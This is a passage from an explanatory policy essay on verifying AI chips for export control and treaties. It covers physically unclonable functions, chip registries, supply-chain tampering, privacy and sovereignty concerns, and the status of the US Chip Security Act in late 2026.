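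Rival states would have good reasons to distrust a manufacturer's database. If a treaty between the United States and China relied on a database held by an American company, Chinese officials might fear that Washington could obtain it and make false accusations. American officials might fear that Chinese spies would steal it and use it to build decoys. Using public keys instead would remove the danger of theft, but Chinese officials would still have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't tampered with the chips. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would affect every chip in a production run.

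Both governments could attend enrolment and record the same public keys. They would then agree on which keys belong in the registry, but attending would not show them how a chip stores its key.

The problem is worse when the chip's owner also made it. A government could build a circuit that only looks like a PUF and calculates its responses from a stored secret. The circuit could pass every test at enrolment, since a well-designed calculation produces responses that look just as random as physical ones. The government could then put the same secret in as many decoys as it liked. A verifier can't tell from the responses alone whether they come from real manufacturing differences.

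The verifier would have to examine the hardware and perhaps the manufacturing process. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* has a section on mutual verification of hardware and code, in which each side checks for itself the equipment that both rely on. For a PUF, the two sides could agree on a design, watch the chips being made, and take some finished chips apart to compare them with the design. Those chips would have to be picked at random from the production line so that the manufacturer couldn't prepare good ones for inspection.

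This kind of verification is a long way off. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The framework's developers consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible. O'Gara and colleagues say that hidden modifications become harder to find as chips become more complex. A small, separate security chip would be easier to examine than a whole accelerator, but the verifier would then need evidence that nobody could move it to another machine.

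### Privacy and sovereignty

Many people will be suspicious of any government plan to put an identity check inside a chip, partly because of the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls, with a backdoor that would let government agencies listen once they had established their authority to do so. Critics objected to the surveillance and found weaknesses in the technology, and few manufacturers used it.

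A registry that links every chip to an owner and a place could reveal a company's plans or the size of a military data centre, even though a PUF is not a backdoor and an identity check doesn't have to reveal a chip's data. Ansari relays a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such registries. A GPU's natural fingerprint is a further concern because the owner can't switch it off.

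Regulators can limit the intrusion by covering only high-end AI chips for data centres, which would leave gaming hardware exempt. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A timing check also reveals less than a satellite position, since it gives only a maximum distance from each landmark. These limits would depend on law as well as engineering, because a government could later extend the registry or add landmarks.

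Sovereignty is a harder problem. Ansari argues that remote licensing would concentrate power in the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and that importing countries will resist it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which proposals often take as a model, works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors.

An identity alone can't switch a chip off, so a registry should be easier to accept than a licence. Importing countries might still object that a registry makes later restrictions easier, since an authority that can recognise each chip can also refuse to license it. CNAS says licensing doesn't have to include the power to shut chips down at will, and suggests requiring several governments and companies to agree before anyone issues a licence. This would protect importing countries from a sudden cut-off only if they had a say in the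 decision.

### What US law requires

As of early December 2026, US law doesn't appear to require a PUF in AI chips. Current export controls restrict chips mainly by performance and destination. The Chip Security Act would add a requirement to detect diversion, but it leaves the method largely open.

The version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, allows a "chip security mechanism" to use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them. A PUF could help with some of these methods, but the department could enforce the act without one.

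The Chip Security Act isn't yet law. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, the act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. Rehman expected the final text in December.

Industry has opposed the act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, described its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia's chips already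 have keys and attestation.

The evidence of smuggling has become harder to dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

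Huang also told the senators that the supply chain is complicated, because Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into computers. This is a good argument for an identity that stays with the chip through every sale, but either a PUF or a fused key could provide one.

The act's timetable also makes a new PUF unlikely in the short term. Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of the act becoming law, using techniques that were feasible when it passed. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequately secure governance hardware into AI chips. That estimate covers much more than a PUF, but any new circuit would have to be designed, tested and manufactured. For the first round of rules, Commerce would therefore have to rely on inspections, companies' own reports and the keys that chips already have.
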